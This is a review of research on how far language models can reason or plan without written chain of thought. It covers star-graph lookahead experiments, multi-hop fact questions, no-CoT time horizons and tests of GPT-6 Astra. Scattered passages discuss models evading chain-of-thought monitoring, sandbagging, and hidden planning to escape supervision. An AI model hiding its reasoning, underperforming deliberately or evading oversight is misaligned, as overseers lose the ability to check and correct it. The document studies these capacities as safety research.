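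Saparov and colleagues generated graphs so that every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common, and designed them so that simple rules of thumb wouldn't work. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these graphs, each with at most 41 nodes, was nearly perfect at every lookahead, including on randomly connected graphs and star-shaped graphs. Another model, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

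This training differed from Bachmann and Nagarajan's in several ways. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the result, since Frydenlund's models saw 100 million graphs of a single size and still failed. Attention in both directions probably helped, but Saparov and colleagues also trained one-way models, and according to Frydenlund these succeeded on general graphs too. The most likely cause is therefore the range of depths. Xu and colleagues later tested the effect of removing that range by training on one depth at a time.

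### The method the models learned

Saparov and colleagues also investigated how their trained models found the answer. They ran a model on one graph, then changed its attention weights one at a time, setting each to zero or to a high value. If this lowered the score of the model's answer by more than a set amount, they marked that attention step as important. They then worked back through the earlier layers to find the steps that these depended on.

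To find out what information each important step used, the researchers replaced one node number in the input, or removed the information about one token's position, and checked whether the step changed. They could then link the steps from the input to the answer.

These chains were consistent with the merging method from the previous section, which joins short path segments into longer ones. The models merged segments for every node in parallel, including nodes that turned out to be irrelevant.

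The researchers examined 2,000 graphs, 100 for each lookahead. They counted a graph as explained only if an unbroken series of merges linked every node on the correct path to the final answer. In the trained models, the merging method explained almost all the graphs. The same analysis didn't find it in an untrained model.

This is stronger evidence than a probe would give because it rests on interventions, but it isn't a complete account. The researchers discarded attention steps that didn't fit the merging pattern, and they say a model may use other methods alongside it.

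The trained models also merged less efficiently than they could have, because many merges combined shorter segments than the longest ones available in that layer. The models had more layers than their training graphs required, so they didn't need to double their reach with each merge to solve those graphs. This may also be why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 stopped at 14.

### Larger graphs

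Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, giving each model 236 million examples. As the maximum size increased, the proportion of models that learned the task fell almost to zero.

On graphs of up to 31 nodes, a model's size had no clear relationship to how much training it needed to find the full solution. A lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, at least over the range of sizes tested.

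Written steps helped somewhat. In one version, the model saw the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far and predicted the next one. Three layers were enough for every graph size the researchers tested, since the model no longer had to do the whole search in one pass, but training still got harder as the graphs grew. Larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computation for each, so they didn't reduce the total computation. The researchers found similar difficulties when they split each written step into choosing a visited node and then naming one of its neighbours.

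Frydenlund's methods also became less reliable with more or longer branches, and the study tested at most five branches and paths of 15 nodes. Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers won't learn to search robustly through standard training. Their evidence supports this prediction only weakly, because it comes from small models trained only on graph problems. They acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently, and suggest that training on easy graphs before harder ones might help.

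### Failing to learn and being unable to represent

A network's failure to learn a task in training doesn't show that it is unable to do the task. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments on graphs with five branches, GPT-2 Large scored 19.4% after standard training and 99.0% after training with the path hidden. The network had the same layers both times, so it must have been able to represent a solution. Frydenlund also proved that a one-way transformer with enough layers can solve the task. The proof is a solution written in a programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out.

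The experiments support the narrower claim that next-token training on full answers, with every problem the same size, is an unreliable way to teach lookahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that training on stories has the same problem. A novelist may decide on a plot twist before writing the scenes that lead up to it, but a model in training sees those scenes first and can predict the twist from them. The model might then learn to write the twist without learning to plan the scenes that prepare for it.

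Nobody in this exchange tested that suggestion on stories, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. Frydenlund thinks the failure is unlikely to matter much for complex tasks, because small changes to the star graph made it learnable. Ordinary text probably contains many short problems that could prepare a model for longer ones, as the mixed graphs did. But training on ordinary text also gives the model the correct preceding text at every step, so we can't tell from the star-graph experiments how much lookahead it would learn.

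## The star-graph experiment that found a depth limit

Saparov and colleagues' training data covered every depth, so their models could learn shallow graphs first and build on them. Xu and colleagues removed that help by training each model on star graphs of a single depth. They gave it only the correct final answer to learn from and raised the depth until training failed. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and the best fine-tuned language models learned to look five steps ahead.

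### One depth at a time

The model outputs only the first node on the target's branch. Because it is never shown the rest of the path, it can't use the copying shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan found.

The depth of a graph is the number of nodes on each branch after the source, and Xu and colleagues count one latent step for each node. They left out depth two because the answer then appears beside the target in the list of connections, where a model can copy it. They started at depth three. If a model learned those graphs, they reset it to its original weights and trained it on depth four, so nothing it had learned at depth three carried over. At each depth, they trained a separate copy of the model for each number of branches (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10).

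Counting steps this way assumes that a model works backward one connection at a time. A model that merged path segments would need fewer rounds of computation, so success on a five-step graph doesn't prove that the model carried out five operations in a row.

### Measuring skill

Accuracy is hard to compare across these graphs, because a guess is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. Xu and colleagues convert it into a skill score, where k is the number of branches:

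skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 0 means the model is as accurate as random guessing, and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 0.7 gives (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40 with two branches, and (0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.67 with ten. The score is negative if a model does worse than guessing, for example by naming nodes that aren't next to the source.

To guard against luck, the researchers credit a model with planning at a given depth only if guessing would match its accuracy at most once in 100,000 tries. The model has to meet this standard for only one of the five branch counts. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, it needs 26 correct answers, where guessing would give about 10. With 2,048 test graphs, about 13% correct is enough, so a model can qualify at a depth where it gets most answers wrong.

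### How deep the trained models got

Xu and colleagues trained the smallest model, a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, from random weights. The others had already been trained on ordinary text: four models from Alibaba's open Qwen family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned these, continuing their training on the new task.

The table gives the branch counts that each model solved. A dash marks depths beyond the one where the model had already failed.

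| Model | Training examples | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | all | none | – | – |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | all | 3, 4, 5, 10 | none | – |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | all | all | none | – |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | all | all | 4, 5 | none |
| GPT-4o | 100 | all | all | 2, 3, 5, 10 | none |

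Almost no skill scores fall between success and failure. Every success scores at least 0.96, and every failure scores between −0.11 and 0.08.

Qwen 2.5-7B could handle ten branches but reached only the same depth as the small transformer, despite having more than 4,000 times as many parameters. Larger versions of the small transformer, with 16 or 32 layers, up to eight attention heads instead of one, or up to four times the width, also failed at four steps. A 32-layer network has eight layers for each step of a four-step problem, so a shortage of layers probably doesn't explain the failure.

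GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of six nodes (13 nodes in total) but solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 in total), so graph size does not explain the failures either.

Training went through two stages. The small transformer first learned to name any node next to the source, which raised its accuracy to that of guessing among those nodes. It then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or memorised its training graphs, so that its loss kept falling on those graphs and rose on new ones. With ten branches, it didn't get through the first stage. The Qwen models always did, and failed only in the second. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument predicts this sudden jump, since a partly correct method gets no credit.

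### Signs of tracing back from the target

To see how the small transformer found its answers, Xu and colleagues measured attention from the last input token. They calculated the share of its attention to the list of connections that fell on the correct branch. With four branches, attention spread evenly over the graph would give a share of 0.25.

Networks that failed to learn the task had almost exactly this even spread. In networks that learned it with three or more branches, the share was much higher. With four or five branches, the early layers attended to the target and the later layers to connections closer and closer to the source, which is consistent with tracing back.

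With two branches, the share stayed near one half even in a network that solved the task. The researchers suggest that the network followed one branch forwards from the source and chose the other if the first didn't end at the target.

This evidence is weaker than Saparov and colleagues' evidence, which came from interventions on their models. Attention to the right connections is consistent with tracing back, but the researchers didn't alter the attention to see whether the answer changed. They also examined only the small transformer, so the larger models may work differently.

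### Prompting GPT-5.4

OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could only prompt it. They switched off its hidden reasoning and gave it either no examples or three solved graphs of the same size. By their criterion, it reached a depth of five steps without examples and seven with them.

GPT-5.4 declined gradually, whereas the fine-tuned models failed abruptly. With examples, its average skill was 0.99 at four steps, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. Without examples, it was 0.86, 0.46 and 0.19 at the same depths. A single depth limit describes such a gradual decline poorly, and the limit depends heavily on the size of the test. On six-step graphs with ten branches and no examples, GPT-5.4 got 25 of 100 right, and one more correct answer would have raised its reported limit from five to six.

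GPT-5.4 started with whatever it had learned in earlier training, which the researchers couldn't control, so its result with examples doesn't measure whether a model can discover the strategy from final answers at one depth. The researchers treat its depth of seven as a lower bound on what fine-tuning would achieve, since fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting for every model on which they could try both. That is reasonable, but a lower bound doesn't establish a maximum, and researchers have since tested newer models without written reasoning.

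The same problem affects the fine-tuned language models to some extent. GPT-4o had an average skill of 0.68 on three-step graphs before it received any examples, so fine-tuning on 100 graphs probably strengthened a method it already partly had. Only the small transformer had to learn the whole strategy from scratch.

### Graphs deeper than the training graphs

Xu and colleagues next took the version of each model that had mastered its hardest graphs and tested it on depths from three to ten, without further training. All the language models were nearly perfect up to the depth they had trained on, and all except Qwen 2.5-7B did better than chance at least one step beyond it. Qwen 3-32B, trained on five-step graphs, stayed above chance up to eight steps, even though models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance.

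The headline figure for this test is eight steps. Xu and colleagues also write that GPT-4o stayed above chance four steps beyond its training depth of five, which would make the figure nine. Eight is safer because Qwen 3-32B's result also supports it. Performance fell as the graphs got deeper, so the models still showed some ability at eight steps but were reliable only at shallower depths.

In many of the errors on deeper graphs, the model chose a node on the correct branch but not the first one after the source. For example, a model trained on three-step graphs might be given the branch 4→1→6→3→8, where 4 is the source and 8 is the target. If it goes back two connections from the target, as it always could in training, it stops too early and answers 6 instead of 1. Errors of this kind made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors but were less common in stronger models. The researchers suggest this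 may be because larger models learn several strategies at once. Models that had only learned to guess never showed the pattern.

Xu and colleagues conclude that execution is also limited, because the models have learned the method but can't carry it through enough steps. There is a simpler explanation for Qwen 2.5-7B. Its training graphs all had three steps, so it may have learned to go back a fixed number of steps without checking whether it had reached the source. That explanation doesn't work for Qwen 3-32B, which trained on five-step graphs and also solved three-step and four-step ones. It must have had some way to detect when to stop, so its failures on much deeper graphs are better evidence of a limit on execution.

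### Teaching the steps in writing

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the target before giving the answer. For the branch 4→1→6→3 with target 3, the model writes 3, 6, 1, and the last number is its answer. The Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates and almost perfectly solved 20-step graphs, the deepest the researchers tried. The small transformer also solved 20-step graphs, except those with ten branches.

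The researchers take this as confirmation that discovery is the bottleneck. But writing out the steps changes two things at once, because the training data now includes every step and each forward pass only has to find one node. The task is easy with written reasoning, but we can't infer from this experiment how many steps the same models could make without writing them out.

A better test is to train the network to write out the steps, then remove them from the training text one at a time. Yuntian Deng and colleagues developed this method, called implicit or internalized chain of thought, in earlier work. The network first learns to write 3, 6, 1, then 6, 1, and finally just 1. Each time a number is removed, the network has to carry out one more step in its hidden activations.

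With this training, the small transformer solved six-step graphs with two branches, twice the depth it had reached when trained on final answers. The network was the same size in both cases, so it had the capacity to solve these graphs, but training on final answers had not taught it how.

The gain didn't extend to wider graphs. With three, four or five branches, the network still managed only three steps, and with ten branches it failed at every depth. At seven steps with two branches, it got every test graph wrong. Two branches may be a special case, because a network can follow one branch and infer the answer by elimination.

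Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to the small network's limited capacity. They may be right, but Saparov and colleagues' six-layer models looked up to 20 steps ahead in graphs of up to 41 nodes, while a four-step graph with three branches has only 13 nodes. The comparison isn't exact, because the six-layer models used attention in both directions and much more training data. Still, it leaves open the possibility that removing the written steps is itself an unreliable way to train.

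### Discovery and execution

Qwen 3-32B provides the clearest evidence that discovering a planning strategy and executing it are separate abilities. It failed to learn six-step graphs from six-step examples but solved some of them after training on five-step examples. If the network had been unable to carry out six latent steps, it would have failed both times.

The distinction also reconciles Xu and colleagues' results with those of Saparov and colleagues, whose mixture of depths made discovery easier. Saparov and colleagues' much smaller models went beyond eight steps, so eight isn't a general limit on execution.

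Bachmann and Nagarajan reported complete failure, but the shortest paths they tested had five nodes, including the source. Xu and colleagues would count that as four steps, and the small transformer in their study also failed at that depth, though it could learn three steps.

Mixing depths may not help as much on other tasks. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing out intermediate steps. The models had learned each fact separately and had to combine two, three or four of them. Training on easier questions first greatly reduced the number of examples needed for harder ones, but mixing easy and hard questions helped only modestly. One likely reason mixing helped less here than on star graphs is that every step in a star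 graph repeats the same operation, while each step in these questions can use a different relationship.

### Whether five steps is a ceiling

The larger models were trained on less data, with 100,000 examples for the small transformer and only 100 for GPT-4o. The small transformer was also trained on its examples 500 times over, while the Qwen models went through theirs once. The larger models' gain from three steps to five is therefore a poor measure of the effect of size, because models trained on equal data might have differed more.

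Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limit, and say the cost of fine-tuning GPT-4o restricted how much they could use. But they think this is unlikely, because more data didn't overcome the limit in the open models and because performance drops from near perfection to guessing when the depth increases by a single step.

The abrupt failure is weak evidence of a depth limit, because a shortage of data can also cause one. Yao and colleagues needed 20,000 questions to teach their models to combine two facts, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. Accuracy on four-fact questions was 6.3% with 1 million training questions and 100% with 2 million, so a study that stopped at 1 million would have appeared to find a firm limit at three facts. When the researchers allowed only one possible relationship for each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough for four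 facts, so the need for data came mainly from the number of possible combinations. Star graphs don't multiply combinations in this way if the model repeats one operation, so their data requirements may not grow as quickly.

A later experiment on star graphs partly supports Xu and colleagues' finding. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on final answers again reached only two or three steps, but that the same models went at least five times deeper with a different kind of training.

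The results at five steps are another reason for caution. Qwen 3-32B learned graphs with four and five branches but not those with two, three or ten. It therefore solved five-branch graphs, which have 26 nodes, but failed on two-branch graphs, which have only 11. Guessing between two branches is right half the time, which might leave a model less to gain from learning the real method. But GPT-4o learned the two-branch graphs and failed only on those with four branches, so neither graph size nor the success rate of guessing explains both models' results.

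Chance in training could plausibly explain the failures at six steps. Xu and colleagues give one score for each combination of model, depth and branch count, so we can't tell how often a repeat would succeed. At six steps, Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o were each scored at five branch counts, and all ten attempts failed. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, 3 of 20 runs succeeded. If training at six steps had the same success rate and the attempts were independent, all ten would fail with a probability of 0.85^10, or about 20%. The results make it unlikely that models easily discover a six-step strategy, but they don't rule out a model occasionally finding one.

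All the experiments also used star graphs. Xu and colleagues chose these graphs because they offer no clues except the path itself, and argue that failure on such a clean task is informative about harder ones. But ordinary problems may be easier in this respect, since they often contain clues that reward a partial solution. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares star graphs with binary trees, in which every node on the path splits in two. Next-token training on complete paths stayed at 50% on the star graphs but began to work on the trees, and it improved with more data and larger models. In a tree, the model can't find the next node by copying, and its last choices need less lookahead than its first. Tree paths may therefore provide the mix of lookahead depths that Xu and colleagues removed.

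Xu and colleagues infer that if similar limits hold for other kinds of reasoning, models may have to write out complex plans. This would strengthen the case for monitoring written reasoning. But the inference depends on what models can execute after all their training, and the five-step result mainly concerns what they can discover from final answers at a single depth.

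## Tests of recent models that must answer without written reasoning

Other researchers make finished models answer without writing any reasoning, to find out what the models can execute. The models can use any method they have already learned.

The tester turns off the model's written reasoning, asks a question and accepts only an immediate answer, usually a single word or number. Questions are harder if they require combining more facts or would take a person longer to answer. A correct answer comes from the hidden activations, but the model may have remembered or guessed it instead of working it out.

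Testers also have to confirm that the reasoning is off. Those testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, told it to give its answer as its first token, then checked that OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

### Two-hop questions

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. This is a two-hop question, and Lennon is the bridge between the hops. Models often store both facts but fail when they have to answer immediately. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that a model may retrieve the bridge correctly but not use it in its higher layers.

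A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model worked through the intermediate steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without working out the year, because those words often appeared near her name in training. The researchers therefore left out questions in which the starting item (here, Johansson) and the answer might have appeared together in the training text.

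Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question was where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine two facts. For another 243 pairs, the training data included only the facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

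The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step linking them. Without writing it out, they did no better than chance. Llama and a Qwen model assigned the correct answers about the same probability as answers shuffled at random among the questions.

One possible cause is the order in which a model stores its facts. The layers run in sequence, so the layer that supplies Russ's spouse has to come before the layer that supplies Hay's birthplace. But if facts sat in random layers, the order would be right half the time, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues still tested the idea by teaching Llama the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in the layers above, but this didn't help. In a separate experiment, they trained one of its layers to represent the bridge, which didn't help either.

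The same study found that models could combine two invented facts if both appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. These models could therefore perform two latent steps, and the chance-level result depended on how they had learned the facts. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial experiments can understate what a model can do, while memorised answers can overstate it.

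Models can also fail when all the facts are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt includes distracting premises. A three-layer transformer they trained on such problems guessed for a long time and then jumped to 100% accuracy, much like the successful runs on star graphs.

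*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three birth years and three statements that each said one person was born in the same year as another. Answering the question required combining one birth year with one statement. Transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

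Larger models have since become better at combining facts learned in ordinary training. Answering one three-hop question requires recalling Pushkin's age at death (37), the 37th state to join the US (Nebraska), and that state's flower (goldenrod). Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with about 10% and 4% for GPT-4. Every model in the comparison was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

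For Gemini's scores, the tester added a count from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the model more tokens to process. Without this help, it scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's scores are also less certain than the others because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. The tester had to start the model's reply for it and mark any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, so some reasoning may have gone unnoticed.

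### How researchers fit a time horizon

Counting hops only works for questions that form a chain, so researchers compare performance on mathematics, puzzles and code using the no-CoT time horizon. This is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time without chain of thought.

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, introduced a large set of benchmarks for measuring it. The same team describes the calculation in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Every question has an estimate of how long a person would take. The team corrects the model's scores for guessing, gives each benchmark equal weight and allows for uncertainty in the human times. It then fits a logistic curve, which has this form:

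p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which the success rate is 1/2, and s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 20 minutes and s = 0.55, a model would succeed on 84% of one-minute tasks and 35% of one-hour tasks.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, had a time horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. Before Astra, time horizons had doubled about once a year. The median forecast in *Think Fast* was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

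These minutes don't correspond to a fixed number of latent steps. A person solving a math problem spends time reading it, recalling methods and writing down numbers. A model may recall a relevant result immediately or work on several parts of the problem in parallel, so it could solve a 10-minute task with only a few dependent inferences.

### Astra's time horizon

The team ran Astra on 37 of its benchmarks a few days after the model's release. Of these, 31 required a single-token answer, and the other six required something longer, such as a program. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the single-token benchmarks.

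| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains of up to ten hops | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract grid puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. The comparison isn't exact, because the team gave Astra a different system prompt and one attempt per question, while GPT-5.5 had eight. The team doesn't expect either difference to matter much.

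Astra's time horizon is much harder to estimate than its improvement. It scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so the suite has too few tasks long enough to show where Astra starts to fail. The fitted curve gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a shallow slope of s = 0.276. Success falls from 80% on one-minute tasks to 50% on 2.5-hour tasks, so small changes in the scores can move the horizon by hours. The confidence interval starts at 13 minutes and has no useful upper bound.

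To get a narrower estimate, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The team thinks the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

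A reader of the post objected that the curve fitted to the real data doesn't predict these zeros. The formula supports the objection, since it gives success rates of about 52% on two-hour tasks and 27% on 96-hour tasks. The team replied that a curve fitted to saturated benchmarks isn't informative either, and that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles. With only three imaginary benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate rises to 43 minutes and the interval becomes 10 minutes to 5.1 hours. The upper limit of one hour therefore comes mostly from the assumption. The lower end is better supported, because it stays near 10 minutes with or without the imaginary tasks.

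Astra's horizon also varies widely between tasks. In separate fits for each benchmark, it was about 15 seconds on KenKen and 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from an AI agent's actions. On KenKen, where a solver has to satisfy many constraints at once, Astra fails at tasks that take a person less than a minute. A model with a 20-minute average horizon therefore doesn't have 20 minutes of general-purpose thinking available. This matters for another reader's argument that even four minutes of hidden planning would be enough for a person to consider how to escape supervision.

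The lookup chains are easier to relate to latent steps. Astra answered correctly on all chains of up to ten hops, whereas GPT-5.4 reached a depth of seven on star graphs. The tasks differ because each result in a lookup chain leads directly to the next, so the model doesn't have to choose between branches. A network could also merge neighbouring links, as in the second section, and need fewer than ten rounds of computation. The result is still good evidence against a general limit of five or seven steps on what a finished model can execute.

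The team also added filler after the question, consisting of a count from 1 up to some number. A count to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. In an ordinary transformer, extra tokens allow more parallel computation but not a longer chain of dependent computations. If Astra works this way, depth wasn't the only thing limiting it on these problems. The effect varied by task, and a count to 10 lowered the score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points.

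### Chains of facts

Subramani had suspected that Astra did well on mathematics because OpenAI had trained it on the test problems, and wrote 24 new prompts, most of which required chaining facts together. Astra and OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each prompt at least 20 times with reasoning switched off. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

In one question, the model must name the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. In a longer version, it must first identify the country from its flag, then its national drink, then the grain. Astra answered both versions correctly every time. Sol never answered the shorter version correctly, and it answered the longer one correctly once in 20 attempts.

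Another question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor. Subramani asked the question with four different starting points. If the city is given, the model needs three steps to identify the inventor, count the letters and name the element. Each earlier starting point adds one more step.

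| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The decline is useful evidence because every chain ends with the same part. Astra clearly has the facts for that part, but usually fails when enough steps come before it. The difference between 70% and 62% is only four answers out of 50, so it could easily be chance. Repeated attempts at one question also measure only how reliably Astra answers that question, not how it would do on others of the same length.

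Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Because the questions were new, Astra can't have memorised their answers. It could still have skipped a step if it had seen two of the facts together in training, which is the problem Yang and colleagues tried to rule out. Subramani thinks such a shortcut is possible for some questions but unlikely for most.

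Both models failed completely at a cipher. The prompt gave one coded message with its solution and asked the model to decode another. Each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so "oy" (15 and 25) becomes T, the 20th letter. The arithmetic is easy, but the model has to work out the rule from a single example before applying it.

Subramani estimates that someone who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions that are difficult for Astra. That is well below the estimates of Astra's time horizon, so a chain of unrelated facts seems to be especially hard for a model to follow without writing. A plan to deceive a supervisor might need a different number of hops. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, needs no more than three, but nobody has measured this.

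### Chains of arithmetic

LatentMathBench, a test that its developer published on an online forum, doesn't require the model to recall any facts. It lists the starting values of a few variables, then a series of instructions that change them, and asks for the final value of one variable. A short example with three variables might look like this:

| Instruction | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 7 | 3 | 5 |
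| b = b + c | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| a = b − a | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| c = a + b | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| b = c + a | 1 | 10 | 9 |

If the model must report b, the correct answer is 10. The obvious method takes four calculations in order, because each instruction uses the result of the one before it. The prompt suggests calculating the values while reading, but the model may write only the final number. Difficulty depends on the number of instructions, so this horizon is measured in operations rather than minutes.

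In the first version of the test, the longest chain that Astra got right half the time was about four times as long as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The developer also tried to test Anthropic's models, but Anthropic's service blocked the requests.

The developer then found that Astra could predict the result of some long, simple chains without doing every step. Multiplication and whole-number division make this easier because they produce some results much more often than others. For example, dividing any number from 0 to 7 by 8 and dropping the remainder gives 0. After that step, the chain's result no longer depends on which of those numbers was divided.

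Two stricter versions removed these operations. One only swapped values between variables, and the other used addition, subtraction and exclusive or. Exclusive or compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so 5 (101) and 3 (011) give 6 (110). All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still managed chains about three times as long as the others.

Even in the stricter versions, a model may carry out fewer dependent steps than the length of the chain suggests. Swapping variables closely resembles Merrill and Sabharwal's shuffling task, where merging reduces the number of steps. Mixing addition with exclusive-or makes merging harder, and the developer considers that version the best test of purely serial calculation.

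All of these versions measure the capacity to carry out dependent calculations, which is necessary for planning but not sufficient. They don't test planning directly, because the instructions fix every step in advance and the model never has to compare two possible actions or predict which would lead to a better result.

The Astra results in this section all come from online posts without formal peer review, and the tests used different prompts and scoring. In all of them, Astra did much better without written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models did, so that finding is more credible than any single figure.

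### How Astra could do more with similar depth

OpenAI says that the computation depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If each step took a fixed number of layers, twice the depth would allow twice as many steps. Astra's lead over GPT-4 on the first version of LatentMathBench is much larger, at sevenfold. Statistical shortcuts probably account for some of this lead, and Astra may also have learned to use each layer more effectively. These results support Sheffield and colleagues' description of opaque serial depth as only a proxy for the hidden reasoning a model can perform.

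Subramani suggests that Astra may be a looped model. A second pass through the same layers would give it another chance to retrieve facts stored in the early layers. This could help considerably with the storage-order problem that Balesni and colleagues described.

Suppose a question needs facts A, B and C in that order, and each fact sits in one layer chosen at random. There are six possible orders from the bottom layer to the top. Only one of them, A, B, C, lets the model retrieve all three facts in a single run. If the same layers run twice, every order works except C, B, A. The same calculation for other chains gives the following chances that the facts are in a usable order:

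| Facts in the chain | Layers run once | Layers run twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |

An ordinary network with twice as many layers would stay in the first column because its facts would still be in a random order. In this simplified model, a looped network could therefore answer many more multi-hop questions than an ordinary network of the same depth. Real models may store a fact in several places, which would make the order less important. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, storing the invented facts in the correct order wasn't enough. The order of stored facts also can't explain Astra's lead on LatentMathBench, which involves no stored facts.

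It also isn't clear that Astra is looped. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats the claims about its architecture as rumours. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not recurrence, and finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't identify a mechanism. Even if Astra uses loops, they wouldn't automatically teach it to plan. Arike (2025), in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, notes that Geiping and colleagues trained their looped model by sending corrections back through only the last eight loops. Arike expects this to do little to encourage complex plans in the earlier loops.

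OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. It attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still appeared to have difficulty hiding the reasoning it needed.

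## Reading future text from a model's internal states

Tests without written reasoning show what a model can work out, but not when. To study the timing, researchers look for signs of later text in the model's hidden activations. They have found signs of upcoming words and final answers before the model writes them, but how early these appear depends heavily on the task.

### How researchers train and check a probe

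A probe can test whether a model halfway through a sentence already holds information about the last word. A researcher runs the model on thousands of sentences, records one layer's activations at the halfway point, and labels each record with the sentence's last word. The researcher then trains the probe to predict that word from the activations, without changing the model, and tests the probe on new sentences. A linear probe, the simplest kind, scores each possible word by taking a weighted sum of the activations, using learned weights.

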